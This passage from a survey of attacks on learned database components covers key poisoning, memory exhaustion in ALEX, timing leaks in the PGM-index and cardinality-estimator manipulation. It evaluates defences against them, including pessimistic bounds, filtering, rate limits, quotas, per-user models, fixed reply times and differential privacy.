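A pessimistic cardinality estimator protects a query optimizer from underestimates by returning a proven upper bound on the row count.

Suppose a shop joins its orders to its product reviews, so that each order appears once with every review of the same product. If no product has more than *b* reviews, each order can match at most *b* of them. Likewise, if no product has more than *a* orders, each review can match at most *a* orders. The number of rows in the join is therefore at most

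min(number of orders × *b*, number of reviews × *a*).

Here is an example with three products.

| Product | Orders | Reviews | Rows in the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Lamp | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The bound is the smaller of 8 × 4 and 8 × 5, which is 32. A traditional estimator assumes the rows are spread evenly over the products and predicts 8 × 8 / 3, or about 21. This is closer to the true value but too low.

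A tighter bound comes from sorting the two sets of counts and pairing the largest with the largest. This gives 5 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 27, and no two tables with these counts can produce a bigger join. Storing every count takes too much space for a large table, so *LpBound* (Zhang, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) stores a few summary numbers instead. One of these is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. It is √30 for the orders and √26 for the reviews, and multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 27.9.

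A pessimistic estimator's accuracy depends on how uneven the data is. In the film database used for the Join Order Benchmark, the cast table averages nine rows per person but has about 10,000 for Bob Barker, who presented an American game show for 35 years. A bound based only on the largest count treats everyone as if they had as many rows as Barker, and each further join can multiply the error. According to Zhang and colleagues, early pessimistic estimators were less accurate than traditional ones.

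LpBound was often orders of magnitude more accurate than the traditional estimators in its tests, though it overestimated more as queries joined more tables. Some learned estimators were even more accurate on the datasets they were trained for. LpBound took less than half a millisecond per estimate on average and needed under 4 megabytes of statistics, while learned estimators could be 10 to 100 times slower.

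Overestimates can also slow queries down, because they make the optimizer cautious. But when Zhang and colleagues gave LpBound's figures to PostgreSQL for the 20 longest-running queries in their benchmarks, it chose plans at least as good as those it chose with the exact row counts. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* reports that long-running queries often get faster with pessimistic estimates but short ones tend to get slower. *Sketched Sum-Product Networks for Joins* (2025) says cautious plans are only slightly worse than the best ones, whereas plans based on underestimates can be catastrophically slow. An operator who worries about attacks may accept a small slowdown on many short queries to avoid a few that run for hours.

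### Caps, lower bounds and outdated statistics

A bound gives much less protection if the database uses it only to cap another estimator's predictions. If a poisoned estimator predicts one row for the shop's join, the cap of 32 leaves that prediction unchanged, and the optimizer still chooses a nested loop. *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds* (Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that caps correct only overestimates, while the database systems tested in the paper overwhelmingly underestimate.

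xBound calculates the fewest rows a join can return. In the shop example, pairing the largest counts with the smallest gives 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 15. If every product has at least one order and one review, the join returns at least 15 rows, so the database can raise any lower prediction to 15.

Underestimates can do damage even without an attacker. In February 2026, one in 10,000 query stages in production on Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse needed more than 70 times the processor capacity the system had given it. On a benchmark built from Stack Overflow data, xBound corrected 23.6 percent of Fabric's underestimates and made queries up to 20.1 times faster. The current version handles only joins in which all the tables share the same key.

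An attacker could probably weaken xBound by inserting a single key. xBound first has to prove that the two tables share some values, using the smallest and largest value in each column. If one column contains 90 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the other contains 80, at least 70 must appear in both. But if the attacker adds the key ten billion to the first column, its other values could be almost anywhere up to ten billion, so the proof fails and the lower bound drops to zero, which is still correct but no longer useful.

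An attacker can also make upper bounds too loose. Inserting many reviews of one product raises *b*, which raises the bound for every query that joins reviews to orders. The likely result is a cautious plan, which usually does far less harm than a plan based on an underestimate.

An upper bound is guaranteed only if the data matches the stored statistics, which may be out of date. The database can allow for this by counting insertions. If *m* rows have been inserted since it last measured *b*, no value can now occur more than *b* + *m* times. This keeps the bound valid but can make it very loose. Adding 0.8 percent to the rows in the film database's cast table would raise the limit on rows for any one person from about 10,000 to 298,000.

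Pessimistic estimators resist the simplest attack by Li and colleagues, in which someone inserts a row with a new identifier after the estimator has learned that no such row exists. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* describes keeping separate statistics for the most common values and using the worst figures among the remaining values for everything else. The estimator therefore allows for an unfamiliar identifier matching as many rows as the worst of the less common values, instead of predicting zero.

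### Making single keys matter less

Designers can also try to make the model itself harder to disturb. In small tests by Bachfischer and colleagues, methods such as LogTE kept lookup times fairly stable under poisoning, which is some evidence that this can work.

Robust regression works best when the harmful points lie far from the others and the method can largely ignore them. Poisoning an index also moves the legitimate points. Suppose an index holds 1,000 widely and evenly spaced keys, and an attacker inserts 50 consecutive keys in the middle. The 500 legitimate keys above the new ones all move up by 50 positions, and a better method could not ignore them as outliers. No single line can predict every key's position to within much less than 25 positions, because the ranks jump by 50 over almost no distance.

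A robust method can still predict some keys badly. LogTE, for instance, allows large errors on a few keys if this makes the errors on many others very small. This suits an index that uses exponential search, but it can work badly for one that stores an error window, because the window has to cover the largest error.

Sato and colleagues attribute the PGM-index's weakness to its objective of using the fewest segments for the keys it currently holds. They call for learned indexes whose objectives also account for robustness.

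Another approach is to transform the keys before fitting the model. A line fits the keys 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 badly, but it fits their base-10 logarithms, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, exactly. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the keys, so range queries still work. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* cites a design called NFL (2022), which learns a transformation that spreads the keys more evenly. NFL is meant to help with irregular data rather than with keys chosen by an attacker.

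A fixed transformation of the keys, such as the logarithm, wouldn't stop an attacker from inserting a dense run of keys. The run would still be denser than the keys around it, so rank would still rise steeply there. A learned transformation could stretch the crowded region, but it would have to fit the poisoned data to do so, which gives the attacker another model to poison. A transformation that could space any set of keys perfectly evenly would have to reproduce every key's rank, which is the same task the index already has to perform.

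### Why an ordered index can't use secret hashing

Hash tables have a much simpler defence. The attacks on Bro and on web servers worked because anyone could calculate where a key would go. If the hash function also depends on a secret number that the program picks at random when it starts, the attacker can't work out in advance which keys will collide.

With a good secret hash function, the 10,000 colliding keys in the earlier example would spread across the table, and inserting them would take thousands of comparisons instead of about 50 million. An attacker who can time individual requests may still find a few collisions by trial and error, but the program can choose a new secret and rebuild the table.

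Secret hashing protects an ordinary Bloom filter for a similar reason, though it isn't enough for a learned one.

Hashing the keys doesn't work for an index that has to answer range queries. To find all orders from one week, a database looks up the first timestamp in that week and reads forward to the last, which works only if the timestamps are stored in order. Suppose the keys 2, 6, 7 and 12 have the hash values 71, 18, 94 and 33. Sorted by hash value, the keys are in the order 6, 12, 2, 7. A query for everything from 5 to 8 should return 6 and 7, which are now at opposite ends of the array. The database could look up each possible key in the range separately, but if timestamps are in microseconds, one week contains about 605 billion possible timestamps.

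A learned index built on hashed keys would resist poisoning because attackers couldn't choose where their keys went. But it would have little purpose, since a hash table can already find single keys without a model.

A secret transformation that kept the keys in order would allow range queries but give much less protection. It could randomly stretch some gaps between keys and shrink others, but an attacker's run of consecutive keys would still have no legitimate keys inside it. The run would stay dense compared with its surroundings unless the transformation stretched that region enormously.

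### Slow insertions and timing leaks

Even an index with proven limits can have very slow individual operations, because some limits are amortised, meaning that they apply to the average time over a long series of operations. The updatable PGM-index has an amortised limit on insertions.

In the version that Schuster and colleagues describe, the arrays have room for 1, 2, 4, 8 keys and so on. After seven insertions, the first three arrays are full, and the eighth insertion merges everything into the array of eight. By the same pattern, insertion number 1,048,576 rewrites more than a million keys. Each key moves through at most 20 arrays before then, so insertions average no more than about 20 moves each. But the user whose request triggers the merge may have to wait for all of it.

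With about a billion keys, an insertion that triggers a merge could take several seconds. Fitting the new segments alone would take about four seconds at the speed Ferragina and Vinciguerra reported. An attacker who knew how many keys the index held might time an insertion to cause this delay at a busy moment, but couldn't do so often, because the next merge of that size would need another billion insertions. An operator could merge arrays in the background, but this would use extra memory while the old and new copies both exist. A B-tree insertion never causes such a delay, because it splits at most one node on each level.

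Limits on time and memory also don't protect privacy. The PGM-index has such limits on all its operations, but Schuster and colleagues still used its lookup times to tell two distributions of keys apart. Reducing the permitted error ε from 128 to 8 shrank the gap in lookup times by more than half but didn't remove it. With ε = 8, lookups took 204 nanoseconds with one distribution and 182 with the other, even though the index had three levels for both.

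Making every lookup take the same time would hide the difference, but Schuster and colleagues note that this would cancel the speed gain the model is meant to provide. In their experiments, every reply would then have been slower than the B-tree's, so an operator willing to accept that delay would do better with the B-tree.

A fallback might create a new timing leak. A hybrid index uses either a model or a B-tree for each part of the key range, depending on the keys in that part, and the two take different amounts of time to search. A user with keys in several parts could compare lookup times and might learn where other people's keys were irregular.

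## Filtering, rate limits and isolation as defences

Fallback structures limit the harm a bad key does once it is in the index. An operator can also try to filter out bad keys, limit how fast users can send keys, or give users separate models. These precautions are common for websites and conventional databases, but the case for using them with learned components still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

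### Why TRIM keeps the poison

TRIM, the filter for poisoned regression, repeatedly fits a line and discards the points furthest from it. Kornaropoulos and colleagues give two reasons why it should do badly on an index. First, removing a key changes the rank of every later key, so TRIM would have to recalculate its data in every round, which they expect to be extremely slow. Second, poison keys sit where legitimate keys are already dense. In one illustration, 10 poison keys added to 90 evenly distributed keys gathered in such a region and raised the error 7.4-fold.

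Filtering can fail badly, as the four-key index from earlier sections shows. The legitimate keys are 2, 6, 7 and 12, and the most damaging single poison key is 5. Suppose the defender knows that exactly one key is poison, tries leaving out each key in turn, and recalculates the ranks each time.

| Key left out | Mean squared error of the other four |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.207 |
| 5 (the poison) | 0.067 |
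| 6 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.107 |

The best fit comes from leaving out 6, so the defender discards a legitimate key and keeps the poison.

TRIM fails differently. Suppose its random starting set happens to be the four legitimate keys. The line fitted to them predicts position 1.97 for key 5. Key 5 would have rank 2 if TRIM put it back, so its residual is 0.03, while key 7 has a residual of 0.42. TRIM therefore restores 5 and discards 7, and another round changes nothing. The error on the kept keys has risen from 0.067 to 0.111. The error can't rise this way in ordinary regression, but the proof of that requires the other points to stay where they are when one is removed.

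Key 5 is hard to spot because its own position is almost perfect, and it causes error by pushing 6, 7 and 12 up a rank. This example has only five keys, and a long run of poison keys is easier to detect. Kornaropoulos and colleagues made their argument without running TRIM on an index of any size. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* mentions looking for keys with an unusually large influence on the CDF as a possible alternative, but doesn't evaluate it.

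### Looking for suspicious runs

The attack on the PGM-index by Sato and colleagues might be easier to detect, because it inserts poisoned keys in runs of consecutive integers. If legitimate keys are typically billions apart, a run of 257 consecutive keys is very unlikely to be an accident.

A filter that looked only for consecutive integers would be easy to evade. The attacker could leave gaps of 1,000 between the poison keys. The run would then cover about 257,000 values, still almost nothing compared with the surrounding gaps, and the index would still need a new segment. The filter therefore has to measure how crowded a region is, but real data has crowded regions too, such as sequential account numbers and bursts of timestamps. Allen Jue's *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* recommends inserting genuine keys as a control before blaming a slowdown on an attacker.

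A density filter should therefore work best on sparse, regular data. This helps somewhat, because the attack does the most damage on regular data.

A database still has to store a key it finds suspicious. It could put such keys in a separate B-tree, where they wouldn't shift any ranks in the main index and a false alarm would do little harm. But on the Amazon data, 80 million poison keys added about 6 megabytes to the PGM-index, and a separate tree for them would take about as much, judging by the size of a B+-tree over the whole table. Even a perfect filter would save almost no memory there, and any lookup that failed in the main index would also have to search the second tree.

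### What a rate limit buys

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The next table divides the number of requests each attack needs by two possible limits. The last row uses the earlier estimate for an attacker whose timings vary by about 100 microseconds.

| Attack | Requests needed | At 1,000 a second | At 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one key into ALEX, 256 GB server | 472 | 0.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
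| Runs of consecutive keys into ALEX, 16 GB machine | 14 million | 3.9 hours | 16 days |
| The same, 512 GB machine | 280 to 350 million | 3 to 4 days | 11 to 13 months |
| 10 percent poison for a PGM-index of 200 million keys | 20 million | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Timing a shared PGM-index over a network | 60 million | 17 hours | 69 days |

Without a limit, the attack in the second row took Schuster and colleagues 14 seconds. Slowing it to nearly four hours gives an administrator time to notice that memory is running out. The same limit is useless against the attack that inserts copies of one key, because it needs only 472 insertions. To spread those over a month, the operator would have to limit insertions to about 16 a day. Even 10 a second is a severe limit for honest users, since loading a million records would take 28 hours.

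The last of the 472 insertions causes nearly all the damage. It sets off the chain of splits, which fills memory just as fast however slowly the earlier keys arrived. At the rate measured on the 256 GB server, an operator with 16 GB free would have about 20 seconds to react.

Rate limits are more useful when the harm stops as soon as the requests do. An attacker who can send 10 lookups a second to a learned Bloom filter can cause at most 10 needless storage reads a second. But an enlarged index stays enlarged between insertions, so an attacker can insert slowly without losing the effect of earlier insertions.

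### Slow attacks and shared accounts

Schuster and colleagues consider a more selective defence, in which ALEX would block any user whose insertions caused an unusual number of splits. They doubt that it would be enough. An attacker could stay just below the blocking threshold by mixing harmful insertions with ordinary requests, or could spread the insertions across several accounts. A hundred accounts, each limited to 10 insertions a second, can together send 1,000.

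Just identifying the user would be difficult. A database normally checks a user's identity before the request reaches the index, and the index receives only the key and its record. Passing the user's name to the index as well would break a separation that many systems rely on. Web applications often make this harder by connecting to the database under a single account for all their customers. The customers' names are then available only in the application, which has no information about splits.

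The alarm threshold would need separate tuning for every deployment, because harmless workloads differ so much. Luo and colleagues found that sorted insertions can make ALEX restructure itself hundreds of times as often as random ones. A threshold based on random insertions would therefore block an honest customer who uploaded a sorted file.

The database might also identify the wrong customer as the attacker. According to Schuster and colleagues, ALEX checks a node after every 64 insertions to see whether they are causing more than 100 shifts each on average. An attacker could add copies of a key to a node until it was close to that limit and then stop. Another customer's insertion might then set off the splits.

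For a learned optimizer, an operator could limit each user's share of the training data instead of the number of queries they send. If the optimizer trains on the latest 2,000 queries and each user may supply at most 100 of them, an attacker needs 19 accounts to supply 1,900. This would be a stronger obstacle than a rate limit because sending the queries slowly wouldn't help, but it depends on accounts being hard to obtain.

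### Memory quotas and caps on growth

A quota on how much data each user stores would not catch the most efficient attack on ALEX, because the attack's 472 copies of a key take only about 7.5 kilobytes at 16 bytes a record. The quota has to cover the memory that the index allocates as a result. It then matters which users are refused service when the index reaches the limit.

| Limit | What it prevents | Who loses when the index reaches it |
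|---|---|---|
| Records per user | Very large numbers of insertions | The attacker, or an honest user with a lot of data |
| Total memory of a shared index | A crash that takes down the whole server | Whoever tries to insert next |
| Keys in one node | Very slow insertions and rebuilds | Anyone whose new keys belong in that range |
| Splits caused by one insertion | A runaway chain of splits | Nobody is refused, but that part of the index stays slow |

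A limit on the total memory of a shared index is still worthwhile, because lookups and other programs on the server would keep running after the index reached it. But an attacker could easily stop everyone else from adding data by filling the index to its limit.

A strict limit on keys per node would let an attacker choose, to some extent, which later insertions are blocked. If a shop's index refused to hold more than 400 copies of a price, an attacker could make 400 insertions at $9.99 and stop the shop from adding another product at that price. ALEX's existing limit of 16 MB per node doesn't cause insertions to be rejected, but it doesn't stop the memory attacks either.

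*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* considers splitting a node so that each half receives the same number of keys, instead of the same width of key range. That would spread the copies of a single key over several nodes. However, ALEX uses a linear model to compute which child to visit, which works because the children's boundaries are evenly spaced. With uneven boundaries, the upper nodes would need more complicated models.

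Another proposed defence targets the attack that makes data nodes expand. The index would put new keys in a fixed-size buffer and merge them into the main array later, so it wouldn't need to leave gaps throughout the array, but the merges would require extra copying. Forbidding repeated keys would stop the attack that inserts duplicates, but it would make ALEX unsuitable for columns such as dates. The only change Yang and colleagues tested was the modified ALEX described earlier, which expands nodes instead of splitting them and becomes extremely slow under attack.

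### Separate models for separate users

An operator can avoid many of these problems by giving each user a separate model, so that a malicious user cannot slow down or spy on others through a shared one.

Giving each user a separate index can take little extra memory. Suppose 10,000 users each store 20,000 uniformly random keys. A shared PGM-index with ε = 128 needs about 3,400 segments for all 200 million keys. Separate indexes need about 10,000, because each user needs at least one segment and one is normally enough for that many random keys. At about 16 bytes a segment, the total rises from 54 to 160 kilobytes, while the keys take 1.6 gigabytes. The greater drawback is that queries covering everyone's data have to search every index. An administrator who wants all the orders from one week would have to search 10,000 indexes instead of one.

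Isolation harms a learned query optimizer more, because the optimizer can no longer learn from other users' queries. If 200 users contribute equally to a training set of 2,000 queries, a separate optimizer for each user has only 10 to learn from, and a new user's optimizer starts with none. Each optimizer would have to run slow plans to learn that they are slow, and its user would have to wait for them to finish.

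Training one model per privilege level is a compromise. A hospital might train one optimizer on its doctors' queries and another on its billing department's. Billing clerks could then learn nothing about the doctors' queries from how long their own queries take, and each model would still have plenty of training examples. But this wouldn't stop poisoning by someone in the same group, or the attack in the earlier example, where a researcher wanted to know whether a colleague with the same privileges was studying a drug.

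| Who shares a model | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Poisoning of other users' models, and leaks through them | More models, fewer examples for each, slower queries across users |
| Users with the same privileges | The same attacks between groups, but not within one | A few extra models and some lost learning |
| Everybody | Nothing | No extra cost |

Even when each user has a separate model, an attacker with a private ALEX index can exhaust the memory of a shared server, and everyone else's index will crash too. Isolation therefore needs a memory quota for each user. Quotas also work better with isolation, because they block only the user whose index has grown.

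A model's decisions can also affect users whose data it wasn't trained on. Schuster and colleagues describe workload forecasting, in which a database predicts which columns users will soon query and may build a temporary index on a popular one. An attacker who queries the same column and gets a faster reply can infer that others are using it. Giving each user a separate forecasting model wouldn't close this leak if the temporary index still sped up everyone's queries.

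### Making every reply take the same time

Random delays are a weak defence against timing attacks because an attacker can average them out. A random delay with the same variance as the existing noise would only double the number of lookups the attacker needs, from about 6,000 to about 12,000 in the earlier estimate.

A fixed reply time removes the timing difference, as long as the fixed time is longer than the slowest lookup. It also cancels the model's gain in response time, but a padded PGM-index keeps its small size, and the processor can handle other requests while a finished reply waits. If every reply left the server 10 microseconds after the request arrived, a remote user who sends one lookup at a time would hardly notice the wait next to a network delay of several milliseconds. The same wait would be far too long for a program on the same machine that makes millions of lookups.

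Fixed reply times would also help protect a learned Bloom filter. An attacker who can't tell whether a lookup caused a storage read has no easy way to collect false positives. But every reply would have to take as long as a storage read, and avoiding that wait is one of the main reasons to use a filter.

Padding reply times is hardly practical for a query optimizer, because some queries take milliseconds and others take hours, so no single reply time suits them all. The database could round each time up to the next power of two, but a query that took two seconds under one plan and nine under another would then take two or sixteen seconds. The attacker could still tell which plan the optimizer chose.

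Reducing ε narrowed the timing gap in the PGM-index but did not close it, so it cannot replace padding. With ε at 16 and the index left in memory between lookups, the gap was 6 nanoseconds, compared with 13 for the B-tree. It grew to 24 nanoseconds when Schuster and colleagues rebuilt the index for each lookup.

### Differential privacy

Tirmazi applied differential privacy to Bloom filters. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^η, where η sets the strength of the guarantee. This parameter is usually written ε, but we use η here to avoid confusion with the PGM-index's ε.

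In the earlier example, a previous run of a query raised Bao's chance of choosing setting A from 30 to 80 percent, so an attacker who saw the effect of setting A became 73 percent sure that somebody had run the query. With η = 0.1, one earlier run could raise that chance from 30 to at most 33 percent, and the attacker would be about 52 percent sure.

The same limit prevents Bao from learning much from that run, so if setting A is the better choice, the user who ran the query once before gets almost no benefit from having done so. A looser limit of η = 1 would let the figure rise to 74 percent, but the attacker could then be 71 percent sure, nearly as sure as with no protection. Common queries benefit more because the effects of separate runs can add up. If 20 people had each run the query once, the figure could rise to 90 percent even with η = 0.1. Differential privacy therefore suits an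 optimizer whose users run similar queries, but it protects a user less if that user runs the same query many times.

Differential privacy would do little to prevent the timing attack on the PGM-index. That attack reveals the overall distribution of other users' keys, and differential privacy by design allows a system to reveal general facts about a large group. Adding noise to the index's model wouldn't be enough to hide individual keys either, because the time to correct a prediction depends on the record's actual position, which other users' keys affect however private the model is.

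Schuster and colleagues knew of no work on learned systems that had considered such defences, and called the defences' effect on performance an open question. The differentially private index for encrypted databases came later, but it protects against a different leak.

### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow tracking labels data with its owner and carries the labels through each step of a program, so that a developer can see whose data may affect a result. Schuster and colleagues suggest attaching labels to the steps that prepare training data, or to the arrays of numbers inside a model. They also want designers of learned systems to report new information flows the way they report worst-case bounds.

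The labels quickly become uninformative when users share a model. Once an optimizer has trained on everyone's queries, every plan it chooses carries everyone's label, so the system would block either all of its output or none of it, depending on how strict the system is. The tracking also has to treat running time as an output, because a learned index returns the correct record regardless of the labels.

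Schuster and colleagues suggest that a system could remove a label after applying a defence such as differential privacy. Nobody has settled how strong the privacy guarantee would need to be. Without a rule for this, tracking is mainly useful during system design, when it could show a developer that one customer's queries affect another's waiting time.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

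The table includes the main defences from earlier sections. "Tested" means researchers measured the defence under the attack, "argued" means reasoning or calculation supports the entry, and "proposed" means someone has suggested the defence without working out its effect. A dash means the defence isn't designed for that attack.

| Defence | Poisoning before an index is built | Memory attacks on ALEX | Forced false positives | Timing attacks |
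|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or monitoring | Argued: TRIM would discard legitimate keys | Proposed | Proposed | – |
| Rate limits | Argued: adds hours or days | Argued: almost useless against copies of one key | Argued: limits needless reads per second | Argued: useless if one reply is enough |
| Memory quotas | Argued: limits the index's growth | Argued: prevents a crash but may block honest users | – | – |
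| Expanding ALEX's nodes instead of splitting them | – | Tested: stops runaway splits but allows severe slowdowns | – | – |
| Separate models | Argued: protects other users | Argued: needs separate memory quotas too | – | Argued: closes leaks through the model |
| Fixed reply times | – | – | Argued: hides which keys succeeded | Argued: works for lookups, impractical for whole queries |
| Differential privacy | – | – | – | Proposed: wouldn't hide a key distribution |
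| Information-flow tracking | – | – | – | Proposed: finds leaks but doesn't close them |
| Worst-case bounds | Tested: the PGM-index's bound holds, but much of its advantage can disappear | Argued: the PGM-index should resist them | – | Tested: the PGM-index still leaks |
| Secret permutation of keys | – | – | Argued: proven secure, but tests covered only ordinary lookups | – |
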